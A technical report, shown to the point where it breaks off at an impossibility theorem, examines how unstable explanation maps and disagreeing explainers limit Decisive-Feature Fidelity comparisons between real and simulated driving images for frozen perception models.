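# How unstable explanation maps limit comparisons of a model's decisive features

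## Explanation maps and the comparison of decisive features

Developers of automated vehicles do much of their testing in simulation, where they can replay rare or dangerous traffic situations. The results are useful only if the driving model responds to a simulated scene as it would to the real one. A simple check is to give the model a real camera image and a simulated copy of the same scene. If the steering angles match, the pair has good output agreement. But the model may still have relied on different evidence in each image, such as the lane edges in one and a rendering flaw in the sky in the other.

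An explanation map is an array that scores each part of an input by how much the model's output depended on it, and people usually draw it as a heatmap over the image. An explainer is the method that produces the map from a model and an input. The decisive features are the parts of the input that would change the output if altered, as far as an explainer can estimate them, and the map that represents them is the decisive map. *Quantifying Fidelity* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper first posted in December 2025, defines Decisive-Feature Fidelity (DFF) as the distance between a model's decisive maps for a real input and for its synthetic counterpart, so a lower DFF means closer agreement. The model is frozen, meaning its weights stay fixed, because it is the system under test.

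In their hypothetical motivating case, a perception module outputs a 20-degree left turn on both images of a pair. On the real image, a pedestrian ahead triggers the turn. On the synthetic image, the module misdetects a dog, and a road sign next to it triggers the turn. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026), an extended treatment, gives a more ordinary version, in which the steering angle holds steady while the model shifts from relying on lane boundaries and road texture to relying on artifacts in the sky. A tester who checked only the steering angle would pass both pairs.

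The original DFF paper includes a table of the known gaps in older ways of scoring a simulated image. Comparing pixels is of little use when the model reacts strongly to differences too small for the pixel measure to register. Comparing outputs doesn't detect when the model reaches a right answer for the wrong reason. Comparing the network's internal activations lumps together features that affect the decision with many that do not. The table also lists DFF's own blind spot, an explainer that is not robust, and adds "mitigated" in brackets. How far that mitigation goes is the main difficulty with the approach.

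### The families of explainer

Two explainers can produce similar-looking heatmaps even though they measure quite different things about the model. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey methods that split a single prediction into one contribution per feature, and conclude that all of them rely on assumptions. Each method's definition of importance depends on some choice, such as what it means for a feature to be absent. The survey does not cover counterfactual explainers, but the same point applies to them.

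A gradient map shows how much the model's output would change if a given pixel changed by a tiny amount. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) start from a linear model, where the size of each pixel's weight shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the output with respect to the pixels. The map records the size of the derivative at each pixel, taking the largest across the colour channels. Computing it takes a single backward pass. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes that these maps tend to be noisy at the level of individual pixels. They also describe the model's behaviour only for images very close to the given one.

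**Path-based.** Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, replaces the tiny change with a long one. It starts from a baseline input that stands for the absence of any evidence, typically a black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x. The score of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

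where F is the model's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The scores sum exactly to F(x) − F(x′), a property known as completeness. The map therefore shows how much each pixel contributed to the difference between the output here and the output at the baseline, and the choice of baseline matters. The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero for any pixel that already matches the baseline, so with a black baseline a black tyre or a deep shadow scores almost nothing, whatever the model does with it.

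**Occlusion and perturbation.** These methods hide or alter part of an image and measure how the model's output changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face but left its ball visible, the most probable label changed from "pomeranian" to "tennis ball". They wanted to know whether a classifier identifies the object or relies on its surroundings, which is close to the tester's question about roads and skies.

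Later methods search for the region instead of sliding a fixed square. Fong and Vedaldi's *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) learns a mask that covers as little of the image as possible while suppressing the output. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) lists a constant value, random noise and blur as ways for the mask to remove information. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) separates explanation by deletion, the smallest region one must remove to change the output, from explanation by preservation, the smallest region one must keep to retain it. If either lane line alone is enough to hold the steering angle, preservation can keep one line and drop the other, whereas deletion has to remove both. A standing objection to all these methods, from Sundararajan and colleagues, is that an image with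 part removed may look like nothing in the training data, and the output may fall for that reason alone.

Class activation maps use a late layer of the network, where each feature map is a coarse grid recording where in the image some learned pattern occurs. The most common method is Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016). It averages the gradient of the output over each feature map to get a weight, adds the maps up with those weights, and sets negative values to zero. The result shows which locations raised the chosen output. On the classifiers tested in the paper, the grid was only 14 by 14, so a Grad-CAM map can place the evidence on a car but not on its number plate. The method works for any differentiable output, including a steering angle. But if the sign of the angle encodes left and right, setting negative values to zero discards whatever pushed the angle the other way.

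A counterfactual explainer searches for a small change to the input that shifts the output by a chosen amount, then maps where that change falls. The original DFF paper uses an explainer of this kind, derived from Fong and Vedaldi's method, which looks for the fewest pixels it must replace with plausible content to affect the model's decision. Safaei and colleagues prefer counterfactual explainers because they test an intervention on the image, though they allow that any reliable explainer could be used instead. Networks often respond to faint, meaningless patterns, so a search for the smallest effective change may well find one. *Explaining by Removing* describes how Fong and Vedaldi guard against this with smooth, low-resolution masks and random jitter of the image during the search.

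### Local robustness, map instability and faithfulness

Three properties determine whether a difference between maps is meaningful, but the literature names them inconsistently. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, found papers that use "robustness" for what others call "stability" or even "fidelity". In this report, local robustness is the degree to which a model's output stays the same under small changes to the input. Map instability is change in an explanation map caused by random seeds, settings or negligible changes to the input, and it depends on both the explainer and the model. Faithfulness is how accurately a map reflects what the output depends on.

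A model with one input is enough to show the difference between them. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output equals x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1.

When x rises from 0.999 to 1.001, the output rises only from 0.999 to 1, so the model is locally robust. But the gradient drops from 1 to 0, so a gradient map of this one-feature input is unstable, going from full strength to blank, even though nothing is wrong with the model.

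At x = 2 the gradient is 0, and it is still 0 at 1.9 and 2.1, so the map is now stable. The gradient is correct for tiny changes at x = 2, which do not affect the output. But a reader who takes the blank map to mean that the output did not depend on x would be wrong, because x is the model's only input, and moving it from 0 to 2 took the output from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 avoids both the instability and the misleading blank map here. Its score is 0.999 at the first point, 1 at the second and 1 at x = 2.

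If the ramp is steep instead, so that the output stays at 0 up to x = 0.999 and climbs to 1 by x = 1, then moving from 0.999 to 1.001 changes the output from 0 to 1. The model is no longer locally robust there, and the Integrated Gradients score also jumps from 0 to 1. This jump is not a defect of the explainer because, as Subhash and colleagues point out, a faithful explanation of a fast-changing function may also have to change fast.

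Two inputs on the flat part of the ramp both give blank gradient maps, so the distance between the maps is zero no matter how much the output depends on x. A small distance between maps is therefore weak evidence of agreement in decisive features until someone has shown that the explainer detects this dependence.

### Why two maps can differ

If the decisive maps of a real image and its simulated copy are far apart, the model may have used different evidence for each, which is what the tester wants to know. But the explainer's randomness or settings, the model's sharp local behaviour, or imperfect pairing of the two images can also produce a large distance.

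The maps do change when the evidence a model relies on changes, at least when experimenters have planted that evidence. In their extended paper, Safaei and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a steering model on images with a small patch in one corner. For one copy, the brightness of the patch encoded the correct angle and the road carried no information. For the other, only the road was informative. On 60 new frames, they set the patch so that the two copies matched the original model's output equally well. The decisive maps of the patch-reliant copy put 3.5 times as much weight on the patch as expected by chance, against 0.7 times for the road-reliant copy. Differences between images can't explain this result, because every model was given the same frames. An ordinary DFF comparison lacks this control because it holds the model fixed and changes the image.

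The explainer itself adds variation. The result of a counterfactual search depends on its starting point, number of steps, penalty for large changes and target output. Safaei and colleagues restarted their search five times on each of six real frames, adding a little random noise to the starting image. The maps from different restarts had an average rank correlation of 0.82 for the steering model, and 0.92 and 0.93 for two models that mark drivable area and lane lines. The model and frame were the same across restarts, so changed evidence cannot explain why the correlations were below 1. The distance between two maps when the evidence has not changed is the noise floor, and a DFF value is hard to interpret without knowing how far above that floor it lies.

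Sharp local behaviour in the model is harder to detect. A simulated copy differs from the photograph in nearly every pixel, through texture, lighting and sensor noise, even when every object is in its place. If the input falls on a steep part of the model's ramp, or near a kink like the one at x = 1, those differences can rearrange the map. Rerunning the explainer on the same two images does not reveal the problem, because a deterministic explainer returns the same pair of maps every time. Whether the rearranged map counts as changed evidence depends partly on how that term is defined. On the steep ramp, the model's dependence on its input really has changed, but because of differences that no driver would notice.

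The DFF experiments pair KITTI, a set of real driving recordings, with Virtual KITTI 2, a synthetic set that clones some of those drives frame by frame along the same camera path. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *C-DFF*, a variant that sorts decisive evidence by scene concepts such as road and sky, warn that any mismatch in pose, timing or object layout adds pairing error to the score. If a parked car sits slightly further left in the copy, its part of the map also shifts left, even though the model used the same car. The original paper acknowledges that hidden deviations between the two camera paths would inflate DFF, and calls its reported gaps "conservative" for that reason. Inflated distances are conservative for a tester worried about approving a bad simulator, but they make the claim that output agreement hides differences in evidence look better supported than it is.

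Safaei and colleagues, who introduced the metric, state among their limitations that "DFF's validity depends on the reliability of the underlying XAI explainer" (XAI stands for explainable AI). They average each decisive map over many random seeds and restrict the search to plausible changes, but they expect some noise to remain. Averaging over seeds should shrink the part of the distance that comes from the explainer's randomness, but it cannot correct a misaligned pair or make unfaithful maps faithful. The later papers express no more confidence in the explainer. The extended paper describes the explanation step as noisy and sensitive to its settings, and Safaei and colleagues treat the decisive map in *C-DFF* as an approximation, without claiming that it reveals the true causes of the output.

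## How Decisive-Feature Fidelity is computed

To compute DFF, a tester pairs a real image with a synthetic one, freezes the model, and runs an explainer on each image to get two decisive maps. The tester then averages each map down to a 16 by 16 grid, takes the mean squared difference between the grids, and compares the result with a threshold. The metric's developers published versions of this procedure in December 2025, October 2026 and November 2026. They changed the explainer after the first version, and typical DFF values fell by a factor of hundreds or more.

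### The paired images and the three models

The real images come from KITTI's object-tracking videos, five of which have a synthetic clone. *Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis* (2016) introduced the clones, which cover a crowded urban area, an urban road leading to a busy intersection, a stationary camera's view of an intersection, a long forest road with difficult shadows, and a highway. The paper rebuilt these scenes in the Unity game engine. It calculated the positions of the main objects from the recordings but placed trees, buildings and secondary roads by hand, partly because it had no position data for them. Cabon, Murray and Humenberger (2020), in *Virtual KITTI 2*, improved the lighting and materials but kept the same geometry and camera paths. A car should therefore appear in nearly the same place in both images of a pair, but a tree may not, which adds pairing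 error.

How well a clone substitutes for the real video also varies by scene. Cabon and colleagues ran a pretrained depth-estimation network on the real video and the clone of two scenes. Its average error was 4.13 on the real video and 4.18 on the clone in the first scene, but 2.90 and 6.95 in the second.

The DFF developers matched frames by scene, camera and frame number. They used only the "clone" condition, which imitates the original lighting and weather, and left out the fog, rain and rotated-camera variants, which gave 2,126 pairs. In the original paper, they set thresholds on 1,701 pairs (the calibration split) and tested on the other 425. They describe this as an 80/20 split by scene, but the counts are 80% and 20% to the nearest frame, which suggests that they divided the frames within each scene. If so, almost identical neighbouring frames could be in both sets. In *C-DFF*, the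 October paper, Safaei and colleagues split the data by whole scenes, using the three city scenes for calibration and the forest and highway scenes for testing.

The November paper used different synthetic images. Safaei and colleagues compared each of 96 real frames from the city scenes with the output of ten image generators, which they had trained to turn Virtual KITTI's label maps into images resembling its renders. The November distances therefore apply to those generated images, not to the Virtual KITTI 2 renders.

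All three papers test the same three frozen models. The first is a small convolutional network that predicts a steering angle from an image of 200 by 66 pixels. It was trained on driving recordings published by Udacity, so neither KITTI nor its clone was in its training data. The other two models are parts of YOLOP, a network that takes an image of 640 by 384 pixels and marks the drivable area with one output head and the lane lines with another. The two heads share an encoder, so they are not fully independent test cases. The papers freeze the resizing and scaling of the image as well as the weights, because a change in either could alter an explanation map.

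The developers also score output agreement for each pair. For steering, the score is exp(−|θᵣ − θₛ|/0.2), where θᵣ and θₛ are the angles predicted on the real and synthetic images. The original paper sets a pass mark of 0.7, which allows the two angles to differ by up to about 4 degrees.

### From two maps to one number

Write F for the frozen model, T for its preprocessing and H for the explainer. The decisive map of an image x is

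M(x) = H(F, T(x))

and it holds one non-negative score per pixel of the model's input. Let M̃(x) be the map after average pooling, in which each of the 256 grid cells takes the mean score of the pixels inside it. For a real image xᵣ and its synthetic counterpart xₛ,

DFF(xᵣ, xₛ; F) = (1/256) Σₚ (M̃(xᵣ)ₚ − M̃(xₛ)ₚ)²

where p runs over the cells. A grid of four cells is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the top two cells cover sky and the bottom two cover road.

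| Cell | Real map | Synthetic map | Difference | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky, left | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.0009 |
| Sky, right | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Road, left | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.0009 |
| Road, right | 0.03 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.0001 |

The squared differences add up to 0.0020, and dividing by four gives a DFF of 0.0005, or 5 × 10⁻⁴. Both maps have the same total score, 0.10, but the road's share of it fell from 80% to 40%.

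Suppose instead that the synthetic map is the real map with every score doubled: 0.02, 0.02, 0.10 and 0.06. The evidence is in the same places, but the DFF is 9 × 10⁻⁴, larger than before. DFF therefore reflects changes in both the location of the evidence and the overall size of the scores. In the November paper, Safaei and colleagues separated the two by rescaling each map to the same total. Across the three models, the rank correlation between DFF and the change in total score ranged from 0.50 to 0.75, while the rank correlation between DFF and the distance between the rescaled maps ranged from 0.13 to 0.86. For drivable area, DFF mainly reflected changes in the size of the scores.

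The formula also does not account for how far evidence has moved. Shifting 0.03 from the left road cell to the right one adds as much to the distance as shifting it up into the sky. A slight misalignment that pushes a lane edge over a cell boundary therefore adds as much as a real switch to irrelevant evidence, while movement within a cell adds nothing. A cell covers 40 by 24 pixels of YOLOP's input and about 12 by 4 of the steering network's.

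The 16 by 16 grid is a convention. Safaei and colleagues repeated the pooling on 36 pairs with grids from 8 by 8 to 32 by 32, and the ranking of the ten generators barely changed (a rank agreement of at least 0.86 with the original grid, where 1 is identical). The distances depend more on the grid, because merging cells averages out differences of opposite sign. Going from a 16 by 16 grid to an 8 by 8 one can lower a distance but never raise it, so a threshold set on one grid does not carry over to another.

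### Two explainers under one name

The December 2025 explainer adapts the mask search in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. The mask m has a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it completely, and the search minimises

λ₁‖1 − m‖₁ + λ₂ Σᵤ‖∇m(u)‖^β + E[f(Φ(x, m))]

The first term grows with the amount of image hidden. The second grows with the roughness of the mask, where u runs over pixels. In the third, Φ(x, m) is the image after masking, f is the class score to be suppressed, and E averages over small random shifts of the image. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the trade-off among the terms, and the exponent β controls how heavily sharp edges in the mask count. Fong and Vedaldi ran 300 steps on a 28 by 28 mask, which they enlarged to fit the image.

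The DFF developers run their version with K random seeds and average the resulting maps before pooling:

M(x) = (1/K) Σₖ Mₖ(x)

The two 2026 papers do away with the mask. Their explainer starts from the image itself and adjusts its pixel values directly until the output moves. At step t it lowers the objective

Jₜ(x′) = (s(x′) − s*)² + wₜ · mean|x′ − x| + λ · TV(x′)

where x is the preprocessed image and x′ the altered copy. The function s reduces the model's output to one number, either the steering value or the average probability that a pixel belongs to the drivable area or a lane line. The target s* lies 0.1 away from s(x). The middle term penalises the size of the alteration, and TV, short for total variation, measures the roughness of the altered image. The decisive map is the absolute change at each pixel, averaged over the three colour channels. Safaei and colleagues chose the settings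 in October by an automated search of 20 trials per model, and the November paper has the same step counts and weights.

| Setting | Steering | Drivable area and lane lines |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 80 | 60 |
| Learning rate (November) | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Size penalty wₜ, first half of steps | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Size penalty wₜ, second half | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Roughness penalty λ | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Target offset | 0.1 | 0.1 |

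The explainer runs once per image, with no averaging over seeds. On one graphics card, each map takes about a second and the whole November comparison takes about 50 minutes.

A pixel's score measures how much the search changed it, not how strongly the output depends on it. If the model responded half as strongly to every pixel, the search would need about twice the change to move the output by 0.1, and the scores would roughly double. The doubled map in the four-cell example could therefore come from a model that uses the same evidence but reacts less strongly to the synthetic image.

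The 2026 objective applies its roughness penalty to the altered image, whereas Fong and Vedaldi applied theirs to the mask. The search can therefore lower its objective by smoothing grass or foliage that doesn't affect the output. The penalty's weight is small, but photographs and renders differ in this kind of texture.

The direction of the target also matters. In November, Safaei and colleagues set it "away from its current sign or decision side", so a slight left turn gets a target to the right and a slight right turn gets one to the left. On a nearly straight road, a real image might give an angle of +0.01 and its copy −0.01. The two searches then push in opposite directions even though the outputs are almost identical. Lane lines pose a different problem. They cover only a small part of most road scenes, so their average probability often starts below 0.1 and cannot fall by 0.1. The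 target then has to lie above the current value, and the map shows where alterations most easily create extra lane line, which need not be where the model found the markings it relied on.

The search generates dozens of altered images. The November paper's rule considers only those whose output has moved by at least 0.08, which is 80% of the intended 0.1, and returns the one with the smallest average pixel change. If none has moved that far, it returns the image with the largest change in output. This fallback is a realistic possibility, since the median steering search in an October check ended 0.40 from its target. If one search in a pair succeeds and the other falls back, DFF compares the smallest sufficient change to one image with the change that most affected the output for the other.

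### The scale belongs to the explainer

The two kinds of map produce distances of quite different sizes. The table lists the 2025 thresholds alongside the mean distances for the baseline generator in the November paper.

| Model | 90th percentile, 2025 | 95th percentile, 2025 | Mean DFF, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.064 | 0.087 | 2.38 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Drivable area | 0.570 | 0.699 | 1.50 × 10⁻⁴ |
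| Lane lines | 0.582 | 0.736 | 1.27 × 10⁻⁵ |

Most of the gap, a factor of about 270 for steering and 46,000 for lane lines, probably comes from the units. A percentile is naturally higher than a mean, and the synthetic images differ too, but neither is likely to explain a gap that large. A mask value can reach 1, while pixel changes tend to be much smaller. In its first step, Adam, the optimiser in the 2026 papers, moves each pixel by roughly the learning rate, which is 0.02 or 0.03 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Squaring widens the gap, since a difference of 0.02 contributes only 0.0004.

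If the maps behind the 2025 figures held ordinary mask values between 0 and 1, a distance of 0.736 would mean that the two masks hid, on average, more than a third of the image. That fits poorly with a search for the fewest decisive pixels, so the developers may have rescaled the maps before comparing them.

The order of the models also reverses, with steering having the smallest values in 2025 and the largest in 2026. Safaei and colleagues advise against comparing DFF between models because step counts, learning rates and the output summary differ. The same caution applies to comparisons between explainers. The 2025 steering threshold of 0.087 would pass almost everything if applied to the November maps.

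### What the threshold tests

The original paper sets its thresholds at the 90th and 95th percentiles of DFF on the calibration pairs, each of which consists of a real image and its synthetic counterpart. By construction, 95% of these pairs fall below the 95th percentile. If a simulator's skies contained a flaw that the steering network relied on in every frame, all the distances would be large, but so would the threshold, and 95% of the calibration pairs would still pass. With a perfect simulator, where every distance came from noise in the explainer, 5% would still fail.

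The pass rate on held-out pairs is more informative, but it measures only whether those pairs resemble the calibration pairs. Safaei and colleagues apply the same rule to C-DFF, their concept-level distance. For drivable area, the 90th percentile was 3.99 × 10⁻⁴ on the city scenes used for calibration and 1.67 × 10⁻⁴ on the forest and highway scenes used for testing. The held-out pairs passed easily because the threshold came from scenes with larger distances. The October paper therefore treats the thresholds as descriptions of one data split and not as safety guarantees.

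The exact percentile can also matter a lot. In November, Safaei and colleagues tried cut-offs from the 75th to the 95th percentile. A generator they had trained to preserve steering output passed on 61.5% of pairs at the lowest cut-off and 91.7% at the highest.

The thresholds in the 2025 results are percentiles of real–synthetic distances, so passing them doesn't show that a distance is close to the noise floor. The original paper also mentions percentiles of matched real pairs, which would be a different test. Two real photographs of the same scene, taken moments apart, should give nearly the same evidence, so the spread of distances between such photographs would show how much DFF varies without a simulator. A real–synthetic distance above most of that range would be some evidence of a simulation effect, though that distance would still include the model's response to harmless differences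 in texture.

### The concept-level version

A large DFF shows that two maps differ without indicating which parts of the scene are responsible. Concept-Decisive Feature Fidelity (C-DFF) adds up the decisive evidence by type of object. A separate network, Mask2Former, labels each pixel with one of 19 classes from Cityscapes, a street-scene dataset, such as road, building or sky. Safaei and colleagues reduce these labels to the same 16 by 16 grid and compute, for each class k,

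cₖ(x) = Bₖ(x) / max(1, Aₖ(x))

where Aₖ is the number of cells with that label and Bₖ is the sum of their decisive scores. So cₖ is the average score per cell of the class, and a class that is absent gets zero. The distance is

C-DFF(xᵣ, xₛ; F) = (1/K) Σₖ (cₖ(xᵣ) − cₖ(xₛ))²

with K = 19. The signed differences cₖ(xₛ) − cₖ(xᵣ) show which classes gained or lost weight in the synthetic image.

In the four-cell example, sky averages 0.01 in the real map and 0.03 in the synthetic one, while road falls from 0.04 to 0.02. A developer can see from these averages that the evidence moved from road to sky. The squared differences add up to 0.0008, and dividing by the 19 classes gives a C-DFF of about 4.2 × 10⁻⁵. The 17 absent classes add nothing to the sum but still increase the divisor, so this value can't be compared directly with the DFF of 5 × 10⁻⁴ for the same maps.

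Averaging by class makes the measure more tolerant of small misalignments. If a parked car sits slightly further left in the copy, its evidence still counts toward the car class. For the same reason, C-DFF does not detect changes within a class. Swapping the scores of the two road cells changes DFF but leaves C-DFF at zero. Lane markings count as road because they are not among the 19 classes, so a lane-line model could switch from relying on painted lines to relying on cracks in the asphalt without changing C-DFF.

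The result now depends on Mask2Former as well as the explainer. If Mask2Former mislabels the right-hand sky cell of the synthetic image as building, sky averages 0.04 and building 0.02. C-DFF then more than doubles, to about 8.9 × 10⁻⁵, even though the driving model and its decisive map haven't changed. Such errors may well be more common in synthetic images, because Mask2Former was trained on real photographs.

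Virtual KITTI 2 has correct labels for every pixel, so Safaei and colleagues could check part of this by recomputing the synthetic side with the true labels and leaving the decisive maps unchanged. For lane lines, the average distance on a subset of held-out pairs rose from 2.28 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.52 × 10⁻⁵, a modest increase of about 10% that could still decide a close comparison. The check covers only the synthetic images, since the real frames had no equivalent labels, and it relies on an approximate translation between two sets of classes.

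Small classes are the least reliable, because a few cells determine their average. In one pair that Safaei and colleagues show in the November paper, the class with the largest gain was "rider", which occupied only a handful of the 256 cells. They recommend giving numerical weight only to classes that cover a large area, such as road, building, sky and vegetation. Building and vegetation are the classes that the makers of the clones placed by hand.

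## Choosing an explainer when methods disagree

Replacing DFF's explainer shrank typical distances by a factor of hundreds or more. A tester can easily handle a change of scale by setting a new threshold. It is a bigger problem if two explainers disagree about which pairs of images are far apart, which can happen even when both work as designed.

One example is the two-input model F = min(x₁, 1) + 0.5x₂, whose first term rises with x₁ until x₁ reaches 1 and then stays at 1. The outputs at (2, 1) and (0.9, 1) are close, at 1.5 and 1.4. The gradient map is (0, 0.5) at (2, 1), where a small change to x₁ has no effect, and (1, 0.5) at (0.9, 1), where a small change to x₁ changes the output by the same amount. The mean squared distance between the maps is (1² + 0²)/2 = 0.5. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives (1, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.5). The distance between these maps is (0.1² +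 0²)/2 = 0.005, a hundred times smaller.

Both pairs of maps are correct. The gradient maps show that small changes in x₁ affect the output at one input but not at the other. Integrated Gradients shows that raising x₁ from zero to its actual value adds about the same amount to the output at both inputs. Whether the model "used the same evidence" depends on which of these effects the tester means.

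### The choices built into an explainer

Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to five choices, though few explainers involve all of them. The value function defines what it means for a feature to be absent. To hide a parked car, for instance, one can paint it grey, blur it or fill the gap with plausible road. The reference is the baseline input, such as a black frame. The path is the series of steps from the reference to the image, such as brightening all the pixels together or gradually sharpening a blurred copy. The perturbation distribution determines which altered images the explainer tests, from those with faint noise on every pixel to those with whole regions removed. The propagation rule applies to methods that pass the output score back through the network layer by layer, and it determines how each neuron's share is divided among the neurons that feed it.

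The function f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1) shows how the reference and the path affect the scores. Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) gives each input a score of ½. From (1, 0), it gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1, because only x₂ changes. A path from (0, 0) that raises x₁ first and then x₂ also gives 0 and 1, since x₁ has no effect while x₂ is zero. The scores add up to 1 in all three cases, so checking the total does not reveal which reference or path was used.

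In the min example, a different baseline would change the Integrated Gradients maps but not the distance between them, because the two terms of F do not interact and a new baseline shifts both maps by the same amount. For x₁x₂, the baseline does affect the distance. The maps for (1, 1) and (1, 2) are 0.25 apart with a baseline of (0, 0) and 0.5 apart with a baseline of (1, 0). Image networks combine pixels in far more complicated ways, so a tester who uses Integrated Gradients should expect the distance to depend on the baseline.

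*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a benchmark on flood detection from radar images, examines this kind of variation within a single method. A black baseline is especially risky here because calm water already looks dark on radar, so blacking it out changes the image little.

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces disagreement to two differences between methods, in how they handle interactions and in how they fill in missing features that depend on each other. Its toy model includes the term 3x₁x₂, where x₂ is equally likely to be −1 or 1. A method that scores x₁ on its own and averages over x₂ gives this term a score of zero, because the positive and negative effects cancel, whereas a method that keeps x₂ at its actual value gives 3x₁x₂. The paper proposes dividing the data into regions within which the two methods agree, here x₂ = 1 and x₂ = −1.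 This suits tabular data better than photographs, because the value of a single pixel rarely defines a useful region.

Their account covers only methods that remove features, so it does not explain the min example. F has no interactions, and removing each input in turn by setting it to zero gives the same maps as Integrated Gradients. The gradient map still differs because computing a gradient does not remove any inputs.

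Maps can also disagree because the models differ. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) applied the same explainer, SHAP, to models that made the same predictions on 24 datasets. SHAP scores a feature by its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the two models' feature rankings had a correlation below 0.5. These differences need not be errors, since two models can reach the same prediction from different features. DFF avoids the problem by freezing the model, but its result for one steering network may not hold for a replacement, even if both steer identically.

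### How often explainers disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) provides the main evidence on how common disagreement is. The researchers first interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explainers disagree about the same prediction. Twenty-four said that the raw scores of different explainers are not directly comparable. The interviewees instead judged disagreement by comparing the top features, their order and their signs. The paper turns these criteria into six measures. For example, feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two maps have in common, while rank agreement counts only the shared features that hold the same position in both.

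Krishna and colleagues compared six explainers on two tabular datasets, a set of news articles and a set of photographs. Four of the explainers use gradients: the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, Integrated Gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. The other two, LIME and KernelSHAP, fit a simple linear model to the original model's outputs for altered copies of the input.

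On the tabular data, the plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. On the news articles, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On the photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad.

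In the photograph results, LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole segments of each image, while the gradient methods scored individual pixels. Because the explainer and the feature size changed together, the results do not show that LIME and KernelSHAP are more reliable. DFF's grid cells are between pixels and segments in size, and neither group's result can be used to predict how well explainers would agree on them.

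In a separate study, the researchers showed 25 participants pairs of maps and asked which one they would rely on if they thought the two disagreed. About a third of the reasons given concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned how well the map matched the participant's intuition. Of the 14 people who had met the problem in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, which the paper calls arbitrary, five had no way of resolving disagreements, and two measured faithfulness. The paper reports the first two groups together as 86% of responses.

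### Explainers as local approximations

The grouping on tabular data has a mathematical explanation. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight common explainers all fit a simple linear model g to the original model f in some neighbourhood of the input x. Each one finds

g* = argmin E[ℓ(f, g, x, ξ)]

where ξ is a random alteration of the input, ℓ measures the mismatch between f and g, and E averages over the alterations. The explainers differ in the alterations and in the measure of mismatch. The plain gradient corresponds to vanishingly small noise, and SmoothGrad to noise of a fixed size. Integrated Gradients scales the whole input by a random factor between 0 and 1, and gradient times input uses only factors close to 1. Occlusion removes one feature at a time. Grad-CAM does not fit this scheme, and counterfactual searches are not among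 the eight.

This implies what Han and colleagues call a no-free-lunch theorem. However well an explanation fits the model f in one neighbourhood, its error in some other neighbourhood is at least the distance between f and the closest linear model. If f is linear, that distance is zero, so the theorem sets no positive lower bound on the error. For a deep network, it means that nobody can identify the best explainer without first specifying the neighbourhood.

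The choice of test can determine which explainer does best. On a life-expectancy dataset, Han and colleagues altered the features that each explainer ranked as least important and measured how much the output changed. When they replaced those features with zero, Integrated Gradients, occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP did best. When they added random noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

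For continuous inputs, the paper recommends methods that recover the weights of a linear model. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad do this, but standard Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline returns each weight multiplied by the input value. The choice of method can therefore determine the result of a paired comparison. A linear model applies the same weights to every image, so the distance between its gradient maps is always zero, but the distance between its Integrated Gradients maps can be large just because the rendered road is brighter than the real one. The gradient is better for checking whether the model's rule changed, and Integrated Gradients is better for checking whether each region contributed the same amount.

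### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on what users can learn from attribution methods that satisfy two particular requirements. Sarpong and Commey misdescribe this theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

The first requirement is completeness, which means the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. The second is linearity. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature must get the same score it would get if its function were explained alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP meet both requirements.

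Suppose a user wants to know how the output behaves when one feature moves within a small range around its current value. The two candidates might be that the output rises and that it stays flat. The user sees only the scores and picks one candidate by any rule at all. Specificity is the chance of correctly keeping the first candidate when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly switching to the second, each taken for the worst-case model. The theorem states that

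specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

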